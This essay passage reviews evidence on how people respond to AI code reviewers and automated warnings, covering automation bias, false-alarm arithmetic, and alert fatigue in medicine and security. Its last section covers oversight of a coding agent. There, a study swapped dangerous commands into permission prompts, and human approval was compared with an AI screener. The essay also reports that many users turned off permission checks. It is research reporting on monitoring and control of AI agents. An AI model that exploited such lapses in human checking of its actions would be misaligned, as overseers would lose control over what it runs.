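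AI prompts don't always narrow the search either. In a pilot study of chest X-rays, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, radiologists found a lesion sooner and looked at it for longer when a computer-aided detection (CAD) system drew a box around it, but they also spent longer on the whole image. In Nottingham, median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no prompts to 34 seconds with four or more. Readers may spend the extra time examining the prompts, so a longer reading doesn't prove that they searched the rest of the image thoroughly.

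### Twenty-nine developers with a review in hand

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, ran the closest equivalent for software. They took six small programs, each in a Java and a Python version, and planted 48 problems in them, from misleading documentation to faulty logic. Twenty-nine developers, 28 of them working professionals, produced 72 reviews. For a third of these, they started without a review. For another third, they started from a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4) and could keep, edit or delete its comments. For the rest, they started from a review that covered every planted problem, which the researchers had written but told the developers was produced by an AI.

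| | No review supplied | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Issues kept from the supplied review (average) | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Planted problems in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Different lines that received comments, across all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time per review (average) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |

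Developers given ChatGPT's review reported more issues than those working alone, but most of the issues came from ChatGPT. Excluding the ChatGPT issues they kept, they reported 4.7 of their own, compared with 7.7 for developers working alone. This comparison exaggerates the drop, because ChatGPT had already listed some of the issues they would have found themselves.

The extra issues that ChatGPT raised were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated the severity of each issue from 1 (no need to fix it before approval) to 3 (must fix). The planted problems averaged 2.2 and the extra ones averaged 1.6. One of ChatGPT's comments suggested adding an explanation to code that was already fairly clear. It also missed a bug that made a number converter use base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal.

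ChatGPT's reviews covered 42% of the planted problems on average, and developers working alone found 50%. If developers given the reviews had also found half of the problems ChatGPT missed, the total would have been 71%, but it was only 50%. They may have searched less hard. Alternatively, ChatGPT may have caught only easy problems that they would have found anyway, in which case the total would be 50% even if they searched as hard as ever.

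The evidence on where people commented favours the first explanation, at least in part. Developers working alone found different things, so together they covered more of the code. In one Java program, three developers working alone raised eight issues on lines that neither of the other two had commented on. Three who started from ChatGPT's review raised three such issues. A team that relies on two human reviewers to notice different problems would lose some of that variety if both started from the same AI review.

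The AI review didn't save time. Reviews took longer on average with it, although the difference was not statistically significant and the researchers had to discard 13 of the 72 timings. Even developers with the complete review took 57 minutes on average, because they still had to understand and check each comment. They also added more than five issues of their own, so they were still reading the code. Developers' confidence in the finished review was about the same in all three conditions.

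The experiment had only 24 reviews in each condition, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also couldn't show how habits form, since each developer received at most two supplied reviews. The flight simulator participants needed about 20 minutes to become complacent about a simple routine. A developer who has used a good AI reviewer for a year may check much less than the developers in this experiment did.

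AI reviewers have also improved a great deal since GPT-4, but Yang and colleagues still cited this experiment in 2026 as the controlled evidence on how AI reviews affect human reviewers. In their own benchmark, the best tool caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before a change was merged and 64.2% of those that people found only afterwards. A team that replaced human reading with this tool would lose about one in five of the bugs its reviewers now catch, but the tool would flag nearly two-thirds of the bugs they now miss. The benchmark doesn't establish which group is larger in practice, but a team that keeps both kinds of checking can catch most of those additional bugs without losing the ones its reviewers already find.

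### Judging before or after the AI

Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's review only after the human reviewer has finished a first pass. This would keep the AI's review from influencing the person's own search, but they did not test it. The figures from their experiment allow a rough estimate of the possible benefit. Out of 100 problems, a developer working alone finds 50. If the AI finds 42% of the other 50, it adds 21. A developer who accepts all 21 would reach 71, and one who accepts a quarter of them would reach about 55.

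People may well accept few of the AI's suggestions when they do their own work first. The ICLR experiment described earlier used this order, and most peer reviewers used none of the AI's feedback. People who have finished a task are reluctant to reopen it. If they know that an AI will check their work, they may also rush the first pass, which would undo the benefit of going first.

Medicine has more experience with this order, because radiologists have long used computer-aided detection as a second reader, seeing its marks after they have examined the image. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* notes that studies of this arrangement have had inconsistent results. Effects on accuracy and reading time vary with the disease and the type of image.

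People who judge a case before seeing the AI's assessment can still defer to it, but their first judgment makes the deference easier to see. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms, saw the AI's assessment and could then revise their ratings. When they changed a rating, their reasons were split fairly evenly between the AI drawing their attention to something they had overlooked and trusting the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. If they had seen the AI's assessment from the start, there would have been no earlier ratings to show which judgments had changed.

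Showing earlier comments first can also help. Tufano and colleagues describe an experiment by Spadini and others in which 85 people reviewed code with or without existing comments. The comments helped reviewers find specific types of bug they would otherwise have overlooked. Reviewers can learn what to look for from a good early comment, so whether to hide the AI's findings depends on how good they are and how much they reduce reviewers' own searching.

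Sossavi and colleagues randomly assigned each case so that the second reader saw marks from either an AI or another radiologist. The final decision was correct for 80.8% of breasts when the AI went first and 85.0% when a radiologist did. But the AI was also less accurate on its own, at 74.0% compared with 84.5% for the radiologists. Second readers therefore added almost seven percentage points to the AI's accuracy and only half a point to the radiologists'.

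After adjusting for whether the first reader was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had gone first, mostly because readers rejected its false alarms. They caught the easily recognised ones more often, correcting 63% of its marks on large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of its marks on benign masses.

The researchers also randomised whether second readers knew who had read first. Readers corrected a first reader's error in 19.1% of cases when they knew and 13.6% when they didn't. All four readers had received a summary of the AI's performance and common failures beforehand, which may have helped them use the knowledge of who had read first. Labelling the source of a finding takes much less work than a second full reading, and a team can do it whichever reader goes first.

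## False alarms, rare problems and the decision to ignore a warning

An AI reviewer can be good at finding defects even if most of its warnings are wrong. Serious defects are rare, so a modest error rate on the many changes that have no defects can produce more false warnings than correct ones. Someone who has seen mostly false alarms has some reason to skip the next warning, though it isn't always a good reason.

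### Why a good detector can be mostly wrong

In its simplest form, an AI reviewer scores each change by how likely it is to be defective and raises a warning when the score passes a threshold. Its hit rate is the share of defective changes it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of sound changes it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

A colleague looking at a warning wants to know something else, which is how likely the warning is to be right. This is the positive predictive value (PPV), and it follows from Bayes' rule:

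PPV = (h × b) / (h × b + f × (1 − b))

Here h is the hit rate, f is the false-alarm rate, and b is the base rate, the share of all changes that are defective.

Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes and 20 of them (2%) have a serious defect. An AI reviewer with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10% flags 18 of the 20 defective changes and 98 of the 980 sound ones. Only 18 of the 116 warnings, or 15.5%, point to a serious defect.

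Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would leave about 28 warnings, and about 65% of them would be right. Raising the hit rate to 100% instead would barely help, because only 16.9% of warnings would be right. This is because a warning multiplies the odds that a change is defective, which start at 1 to 49, by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate (h/f). That ratio is 9 in the original example and 90 after the cut in false alarms.

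The base rate matters just as much. If the team became more careful and only 0.2% of its changes had a serious defect, the original AI reviewer's PPV would fall below 2%, although the tool had not changed. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) notes that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often have a low PPV. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) adds that people can learn roughly how often a system's alarms are right, but not its hit and false-alarm rates. The more careful team could therefore easily conclude that its AI reviewer had got worse.

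The PPV also depends on what counts as a real problem. Small flaws are common, so a tool that reports them can be right nearly every time. A PPV of 15.5% is therefore compatible with Anthropic's report that engineers mark less than 1% of its tool's findings as incorrect. That tool raises findings on 31% of small pull requests and 84% of large ones, and surely far fewer contain anything as serious as a broken login. A developer who cares only about serious defects would still find most of its warnings of little value.

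### When a warning is worth checking

The earlier cost rule for reading unflagged changes also works for warnings, with the PPV as the chance of finding a problem. L is again the loss avoided and C the cost of the check. If a check always settles whether the warning is right, it pays when

PPV × L > C

At a PPV of 15.5%, spending ten minutes checking each warning saves time on average only if catching a defect saves more than about 65 minutes. At a PPV of 65%, that threshold falls to about 15 minutes.

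Checking all 116 warnings, at ten minutes each, would take more than 19 hours, and 98 of the checks would find nothing serious. The checking may still be well worth the time. If each serious defect would otherwise take the team 100 hours to deal with, the average check saves more than 15 hours. A low PPV is therefore not enough to justify ignoring warnings. Checking saves time overall if each serious defect would otherwise take more than about 65 minutes to deal with, which a broken login easily would and a confusing variable name probably wouldn't.

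Even this unreliable AI reviewer gives the team a good idea of where to look. The 884 unflagged changes contain two serious defects, so a flagged change is nearly 70 times as likely to have one as an unflagged change. Spending ten minutes reading an unflagged change saves time on average only if missing a defect would lose the team more than about 74 hours, assuming that the reading always finds it.

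False alarms can also cost more than the time spent checking them. A developer might "fix" code that was working, or take the next warning less seriously. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, include such a cost in the formula they give for OpenAI's AI code reviewer. They want findings that maximise

P(correct) × saving − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

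If each false alarm took five minutes beyond the check itself, the break-even point in the example would rise from about 65 minutes to about 92. The researchers also point out that a correct comment, such as one about a typo in someone's personal research notebook, can be worse than no comment.

### Who bears the loss

Similar arithmetic can justify ignoring some security advice. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Herley (2009) considered an attack that affects 1% of users a year and takes up ten hours of each victim's time. Advice that prevented every case would be worthwhile only if following it took each user less than about one second a day. For phishing, in which criminals imitate a trusted website to steal passwords, he used an estimate that 0.37% of users fell victim each year. If each victim lost ten hours, the average loss was about two minutes per user a year. Checking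 web addresses for a minute a day would take each user about six hours a year.

Herley argued that security experts describe the worst case, while users respond to what usually happens. His most extreme example was the browser warning about a faulty security certificate, the file a website uses to prove its identity. As far as he could tell, every such warning users saw was a false alarm.

Phishing sites almost never used certificates, Herley wrote, because attackers preferred to go without one rather than risk a warning. The warnings may therefore have deterred some attacks, which would make them useful even though every one was a false alarm. Herley accepted that certificates were still necessary.

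Herley's argument also applies better to general advice than to warnings about particular cases. Inspecting web addresses takes effort from everyone every day, but an AI reviewer's warnings require attention only for the changes it flags. Herley recommended this kind of targeting because it concentrates effort on the people or cases most at risk.

The main objection is that the person who skips the check may not suffer the loss. Herley observed that banks reimbursed almost all losses from online fraud, so users had little money to gain by being careful. His case about phishing doesn't depend on this, because he estimated total US losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents per online adult. But when losses are large, it matters who bears them. A colleague who ignores a warning about the login service saves ten minutes, but customers are locked out and another engineer has to repair the service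 at night.

Suppose the colleague bears a tenth of the loss. At a PPV of 15.5%, the check is worth their time only if the defect would waste almost 11 hours or more in total, but it benefits the group as a whole once the defect would waste more than 65 minutes. For any defect between those two figures, ignoring the warning is rational for the colleague but bad for everyone else. Better warnings would narrow that range, and so would giving people time to check them or making reviewers share responsibility for failures.

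### How people respond to false alarms

If all warnings look alike, people who weigh the effort of checking a warning against the expected harm of ignoring it should check either all of them or none. In experiments, most people check only some.

When people stop responding to alarms after many false ones, psychologists call it the cry-wolf effect. Manzey and colleagues cite Breznitz's 1984 work and several later experiments in which people who had experienced many false alarms responded slowly or stopped responding. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, mention the effect as a suspected contributor to some aircraft collisions.

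Experiments differ on whether people's response to alarms weakens suddenly or gradually as fewer alarms are true. Manzey and colleagues report that Getty and colleagues found mostly quick responses when at least 39% of alarms were true, and a clear shift to slow ones at 25%. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found a more gradual change. They interrupted 138 students during a demanding task with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so they answered roughly three-quarters of the alarms when three-quarters were true. About 10% answered all or none. The first experiment measured response speed and the second mainly measured whether people responded, so both patterns could hold.

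Matching, or answering alarms at the same rate as they are true, is a poor strategy when people can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true, someone who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time, while someone who answers a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). If only 25% are true, ignoring every alarm is right 75% of the time and matching is again right 62.5% of the time. These percentages count a missed emergency and a wasted response as equally bad, which they rarely are. If missing an emergency is much worse, answering every alarm can be best even when only 25% are true.

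Code review differs from this because the colleague can read the warning and look at the line. Someone who acts on 18 of the 116 warnings in the earlier example may have found all 18 serious defects. Picking 18 warnings at random would have found about three.

Manzey and colleagues tested how being able to check an alarm affects whether people respond to it. Across four experiments with 256 participants, they varied the share of true alarms from 10% to 90%. When people had no way to verify an alarm and half or fewer were true, most of them left a significant number unanswered. This effect was much smaller when they could compare the alarm with the underlying data, regardless of how much effort the comparison took. Workload from other tasks did affect the result.

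This is encouraging for AI code review, where the evidence is usually available. Experiments in which people can't check an alarm probably overstate how readily a developer will ignore a warning. But the same research gives reason for caution when a colleague has six other pull requests waiting. Code is also often harder to check than a value in a laboratory task.

### Whether false alarms also affect trust in silence

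Joachim Meyer distinguishes compliance, which is acting on a warning, from reliance, which is assuming all is well when there is no warning. This distinction suggests that false alarms should reduce compliance, while missed problems should reduce reliance. A perfectly rational person would adjust the two separately, because a system that often raises false alarms may still never miss a problem. Manzey and colleagues cite studies that support this separation and others that contradict it.

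*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) presents the clearest challenge. It is the technical report on an experiment they published in a journal in 2007. Thirty-two students used a joystick to track a moving target while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge showed a failure in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no help, and each of the others had a different automated alarm. The researchers told people whether their alarm was imperfect and which kind of mistake it made.

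| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Many false alarms | Many misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures flagged, out of 40 | – | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms, out of 40 normal trials | – | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Time to respond to a flagged failure | 0.91 s (no alarm sounded) | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Ability to tell failures from normal readings (d′, higher is better) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

False alarms reduced compliance, as Meyer's account predicts, but misses did not. People who had experienced many false alarms took about four times as long to respond to a true alarm as people with the perfect alarm, presumably because they checked the gauge first. They still accepted about a third of the false alarms, and they were worse at telling failures from normal readings than people with no alarm.

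Surprisingly, people whose alarm often sounded falsely tracked the target worse than those with the perfect alarm, even before any alarm had sounded. Their alarm never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms harm reliance as well as compliance.

The researchers offered three possible reasons. False alarms are easier to notice than misses, so people may decide that the whole system is unreliable. The frequent sounds may also have distracted participants. Or participants may have looked at the gauge early to prepare for the next alarm, although the researchers doubted this because the group's decisions were slower rather than faster.

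The early-look explanation deserves more weight than they gave it. This group heard an alarm in 72 of the 80 trials, between 5 and 12 seconds after the start, and 44% of those alarms were false. Checking the gauge before the alarm would have been sensible even for someone who completely trusted that silence meant no problem. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that false alarms take attention away from other work, but weaker evidence that they make people distrust silence. It was also small, with about eight people in each group.

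Trusting an AI code reviewer less when it raises no warnings would have some benefit. In the experiment, every look at the gauge while the alarm was silent was wasted because the alarm caught every failure. An AI reviewer misses some defects, so a colleague who distrusts its silence may find some of them by reading the code more closely.

### When doctors were right to override

Hospital staff have a long record of ignoring automated warnings. Prescribing software warns doctors about problems such as allergies, drug interactions and doses that may be too high, and doctors can usually override the alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors and other prescribers overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts, depending on the study. Experts who examined the patients' records judged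 between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate.

The type of alert made a large difference. The ranges below come from the individual studies listed in the review and differ slightly from those in its abstract.

| Type of alert | Overrides that experts judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Allergy to the drug | 83% to 100% |
| Duplicate drug | 82% to 98% |
| Dose | 44% to 89% |
| Drug interaction | 0% to 84% |
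| Kidney function | 12% to 88% |
| Risks for older patients | 14% to 57% |

Overriding was therefore usually right for allergy and duplicate alerts, and often wrong for alerts about kidney function and older patients. An overall override rate, like an overall addressing rate, does not show this difference. Some of the alerts were correct but not useful, like the CodeRabbit comments that developers rejected as unwanted. For example, a doctor may already know about an interaction and plan to monitor the patient.

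Inappropriate overrides carried more risk than appropriate ones. In one intensive care study in the review, researchers counted 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. Even after an inappropriate override, most patients had no such event, which helps explain why the habit persists.

The experts who judged whether overrides were appropriate often accepted reasons such as "will monitor", but Poly and colleagues note that nobody confirmed that the doctors had monitored the patients. An override judged appropriate may also have been an automatic dismissal that happened to be right.

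*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined 101,492 drug allergy alerts from a hospital in Alabama in 2023. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. In 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug, often after the allergy was recorded, so many of these overrides were probably reasonable.

Prescribers also overrode 98.8% of alerts when the patient had no record of receiving the drug, though they should have overridden fewer of these if they were weighing each alert. When the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening, they overrode 98.5%. Most of these alerts may also have been wrong, since about 90% of all the alerts involved a different drug from the one in the allergy record. Still, such uniform rates are hard to explain if prescribers were reading carefully. Doctors at the hospital told the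 researchers informally that they often expected the alerts and chose a meaningless reason to dismiss them.

### Setting the threshold

Tool builders can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for a warning, but the tool will miss more real defects. The invented figures below show results for one detector at four thresholds, using the same 1,000 changes, 20 of which are seriously defective. The scores of sound and defective changes are assumed to follow bell curves of equal width.

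| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Warnings | Share that are right | Serious defects missed | Time to check every warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 116 | 15.5% | 2 | 19 hours |
| 70% | 2% | 34 | 42% | 6 | 5.6 hours |
| 50% | 0.5% | 15 | 67% | 10 | 2.5 hours |
| 25% | 0.06% | 6 | 90% | 15 | 1 hour |

If people check every warning, the lowest threshold is often the best choice. Compared with the next one up, it requires about 14 more hours of checking and catches four more defects. The extra checking saves time overall if each missed defect would take more than about three and a half hours to deal with.

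The case for a higher threshold depends on people not checking every warning. The lowest threshold produces 18 true warnings and the second produces 14. If colleagues would check every warning at the second threshold but fewer than 78% at the lowest, the second catches more defects. The right setting therefore depends on how people respond to warnings as well as on the detector's accuracy.

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes the experience that led Google to set a strict limit for its static analysis tools, which search code for known error patterns without running it. During one week in 2009, hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings from one such tool, FindBugs. They filed bug reports for 44% of the warnings but fixed only 16%, because many of the problems, though real, were not important enough to fix.

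By 2018, Google required each code-review check to produce less than 10% "effective false positives", meaning warnings that developers saw but took no positive action on. Even a correct warning counted if, for instance, the developer didn't understand it and moved on. Checks that stopped code from compiling had to produce no effective false positives. The 10% figure began as a somewhat arbitrary choice, but the company later found that it suited developers well.

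The team enforced the limit by comparing clicks on the "Please fix" and "Not useful" buttons, and disabled any check whose ratio of "Not useful" clicks passed 10%. In early 2018, reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day, while "Not useful" received about 250 clicks a day. This test is practical but more lenient than the definition, because it leaves out any warning that a developer ignores without clicking either button, even though that developer has taken no positive action.

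A 10% limit matches the last row of the table, where the detector misses 15 of the 20 defects. Google could meet that limit while giving up fewer detections because it mostly ran simple checks for specific patterns. It also held back from more sophisticated analysis, partly because those tools would first have needed to produce far fewer false alarms. As a result, some of the defects this policy missed were ones Google's tools never looked for.

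OpenAI made a similar choice for its AI reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues accepted catching a slightly smaller share of defects in exchange for fewer false alarms, arguing that developers will bypass a noisy tool. Inside the company, developers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, though that rate doesn't account for any defects it missed because of the stricter setting. The researchers also saw fewer merged changes that later needed bug fixes, which is better evidence of a benefit, although they don't report a control group.

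Builders can avoid some of this trade-off by improving the detector. Trębacz and colleagues found that letting a model read the whole codebase and run code helped it catch more critical problems while raising fewer false alarms. Anthropic's tool uses AI agents to verify possible bugs before reporting them. If a similar step removed 90% of the false alarms and 5% of the true warnings in the original example, the PPV would rise from 15.5% to about 64%, and about one more defect would be missed.

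A single threshold for every kind of problem also makes little sense, because a warning is worth showing only when the time it is expected to save exceeds the time needed to check it. If a check takes ten minutes, a possible defect that would waste 100 hours is worth showing even if the chance that it is real is only 0.2%, while a naming problem that would waste 15 minutes needs a chance above 67%. OpenAI lets teams give its reviewer their own instructions, so a team could ask for more speculative warnings about authentication and fewer about style.

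Raising the threshold also makes it riskier to assume that an unflagged change is safe. In the table, an unflagged change is nearly seven times as likely to contain a serious defect at the highest threshold as at the lowest (1.5% compared with 0.2%). But the highest threshold is also where nearly every warning is correct, so people may be most inclined to trust the AI reviewer when the changes it leaves unflagged are most likely to be defective. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

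## How repetition wears down attention

After repeated false alarms, people expect more of them and become less attentive to warnings. Attention can also fade even when every warning is correct, or because there are too many to read. The term "alert fatigue" covers all three problems, but a remedy for one may not help with the others.

### Three reasons for a declining response

Habituation is the simplest way repetition wears down attention. Vance et al. (2018), in an appendix to a study of security warnings, describe it as learning without a link between a stimulus and a consequence. In the theory they use, the brain forms a model of a stimulus when it first sees it, automatically compares later stimuli with that model, and pays less attention to those that match. The model fades while the stimulus is absent, so some of the response should return after a break. A warning that looks different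 should also regain attention.

Overload happens when people have more items than they have time or attention for. A colleague who opens a pull request with 40 comments may read the last ten badly, even if all 40 matter and the colleague has never used the tool before.

People can also learn from experience that the warnings are usually unimportant. One hospital clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said staff didn't rely on the alerts because they weren't effective, "so there's no fatigue involved there", which suggests that rest would not have helped.

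Changing one thing at a time should reveal which cause is at work:

| Change | Habituation | Overload | Learned unimportance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A day without warnings | Partial recovery | Recovery only if the next day's load is lighter | Little recovery |
| Same warnings, new appearance | Recovery | No recovery | Brief recovery at most |
| Fewer warnings at once, equally useful | Slower decline | Quick recovery | No recovery |
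| Same number and appearance, but more of them useful | No recovery | Little recovery | Gradual recovery |

In everyday use, seeing a warning repeatedly is rarely separate from learning that it doesn't matter. Someone who has approved 50 harmless requests has seen the same box 50 times and found each time that it didn't matter.

### Security warnings that change their appearance

Much of the early evidence for habituation to security warnings was indirect. *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, lists 11 earlier studies. Seven of them inferred habituation from people's behaviour or comments without measuring it, and none followed people over time.

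Brain scans measure this effect more directly. For *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues showed people warnings during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and fell further after that.

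A drop this early isn't necessarily harmful, because recognising a familiar box takes less work than reading a new one. It becomes dangerous when a box that looks familiar contains something new. In a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and others, which Vance and colleagues summarise, people saw a rapid series of identical messages before the text changed, and only 14% noticed immediately.

The same research group tried to slow habituation with polymorphic warnings, which change appearance each time. They tested 12 variations and found that four held attention best: adding a symbol, turning the background red, jiggling the box and zooming it in.

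Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017) then tested these four for longer in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*. In their first experiment, they scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes over a five-day working week. Attention fell within each day and only partly recovered overnight, so it declined over the week. Changing the warnings' appearance substantially reduced that decline, and the advantage lasted all five days.

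The second experiment measured behaviour over three weeks, as people installed apps on their phones and saw warnings about the permissions each app requested. People who saw the standard design heeded the warnings much less as the weeks passed. Adherence also fell among those who saw changing designs, but the drop was much smaller and adherence was still high at the end. BYU News, from the researchers' university, put the improvement at 20 percent.

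The overnight recovery and the benefit of a new appearance suggest habituation. Some decline remained even with the changing designs, so people may also have been learning that the warnings seldom mattered. Three weeks is short compared with the years a developer may spend with an AI reviewer, and four variations could become familiar over that time too. If most of a tool's warnings are trivial, making them harder to ignore would mainly waste people's time.

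Habituation can also spread to warnings that people have never seen. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) showed people a frequent notification unrelated to security, followed by a single security warning. People who had habituated to the notification paid less attention to the warning and were less likely to heed it. The effect depended on how similar the two looked, and the researchers attributed it to that similarity rather than to fatigue. In three later experiments, two of them in the field, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2025) found that making security warnings look different or having people respond to them differently reduced the problem. These findings support Cranor's concern that trivial warnings make serious ones that resemble them less effective, and suggest that an AI reviewer's authentication warning shouldn't look like its comments about variable names.

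### Drug alerts and repeated reminders

Before Poly and colleagues found high override rates for drug alerts, van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) had reported in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* that prescribers overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, apart from a few categories.

A high override rate doesn't show that doctors have become less responsive to alerts, since they may have ignored them from the start. In one study in the 2006 review, overrides of a system's allergy alerts rose from about 50% to 75% in five years. Any of the three causes could explain that rise.

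Another study in the review gives some evidence against simple habituation. Prescribers using one system overrode 27% of its alerts about serious overdoses, 53% of those about lesser overdoses and 85% of those about serious drug interactions. They were evidently still telling some alerts apart. But in a separate survey, 22% of general practitioners admitted overriding interaction alerts without checking them.

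In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two possible causes of alert fatigue: overload and what they called desensitization, a declining response to the same alert over time. They analysed records from 112 primary care doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York, who received about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts between January 2010 and June 2013. The reminders covered things like vaccinations and diabetes tests.

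If overload was the cause, the researchers expected clinicians with more work, more complex patients or more uninformative alerts to accept fewer alerts. They couldn't judge the usefulness of so many alerts, so they counted an alert as probably uninformative if the same clinician had already seen it for the same patient that year. If desensitization was the cause, they expected clinicians to accept a new reminder often at first and less often over time.

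Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. Each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats was associated with a further 10% drop. The number of patients or visits made no clear difference. Acceptance of drug alerts showed a similar decline with repetition, but clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts overall, so there was little room for a drop.

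Only six new reminders had enough data to follow over time. One showed an early peak and then a fall, but it was a flu vaccine reminder, and patients seen late in the season had often been vaccinated elsewhere. The researchers concluded that the evidence favoured overload.

That conclusion needs some qualification, because the overload hypothesis included uninformative alerts, which could also teach clinicians that reminders are unimportant. The finding about repeats fits that explanation at least as well. A clinician who decided in March that a patient doesn't need a test has little reason to reconsider in June. Clinicians overrode 88% of repeats when they had overridden the reminder the first time, compared with 52% when they had accepted it.

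The six new reminders are also weak evidence against habituation. These clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, and the experiments on security warnings suggest that habituation to old reminders could carry over to new ones that look the same, so the response may have been low from the first day. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which doctors' response to a new alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial did fall, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

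Even alerts that people usually override can be useful, because a system whose users override 95 of every 100 alerts may still prevent five mistakes. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, reviewed 69 studies and found that alerts improved prescribing in 58 of them. The proportion was lower among the randomised trials, where 8 of 13 found a benefit, and studies that find no benefit are less likely to be published.

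### Permission prompts from a coding agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run commands on a developer's computer, and for most of its history it asked the developer to approve each potentially risky action. Unlike an AI reviewer's warnings, most of these permission prompts concern routine commands and don't suggest that anything is wrong. In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing the prompts by default with auto mode, in which an AI model screens each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the evidence for the change.

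Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic also put the same commands through its automatic screening.

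| | Tester stopped the command | Tester approved the command | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Screening allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers stopped 13.6% of the commands, while screening blocked 89%. Testers stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The screening was equally effective throughout.

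The table also shows that the testers would have added little to the screening. They stopped 15% of the commands that the screening blocked but only 5% of those it let through. Using both would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, barely more than screening alone.

The testers had less reason to be careful than most developers. They were not working on their own code, so they would have lost nothing if a database had been deleted, and they may have assumed that the study's environment was safe. Developers with real data at risk would probably be more careful, though a real deadline could make them less careful.

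The prompts also included no warning that the command was dangerous, so the experiment measured how often people spot a danger for themselves among routine requests, not how they respond to a warning. People might respond much better if an AI reviewer marked the command as destructive.

The fall from 17% to 5% may not reflect declining attention, because Anthropic doesn't report randomly assigning testers to see dangerous commands early or late. If session lengths varied, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Suppose 40% of testers are careful and stop 35% of dangerous commands, while the other 60% click quickly and stop 5%. Together they stop 17% early in a session. If only the quick testers reach 50 prompts, the rate falls to 5% without any change in anyone's attention.

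Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early in a session, so repetition would explain only a small part of the failure even if it caused the whole decline. Some testers may not have understood the commands, and others may have already been in the habit of approving prompts.

Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the prompts, and automatic screening can catch a clearly dangerous command relatively easily. These factors can't fully explain such a large gap, but the study doesn't show how a careful developer working on an important system would compare with the screening.

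In Anthropic's data from real use, users reject 3% of permission prompts and 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic thinks the low figure means that many people approve by reflex. But approving 97% of prompts could also be correct if nearly all the commands are harmless, and Anthropic says most probably are. Plans also give users more to disagree with, since a user can reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach. Still, the contrast suggests that people make decisions when the question seems worth their time.

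Users' settings are better evidence that they want to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

### What developers say and what goes wrong

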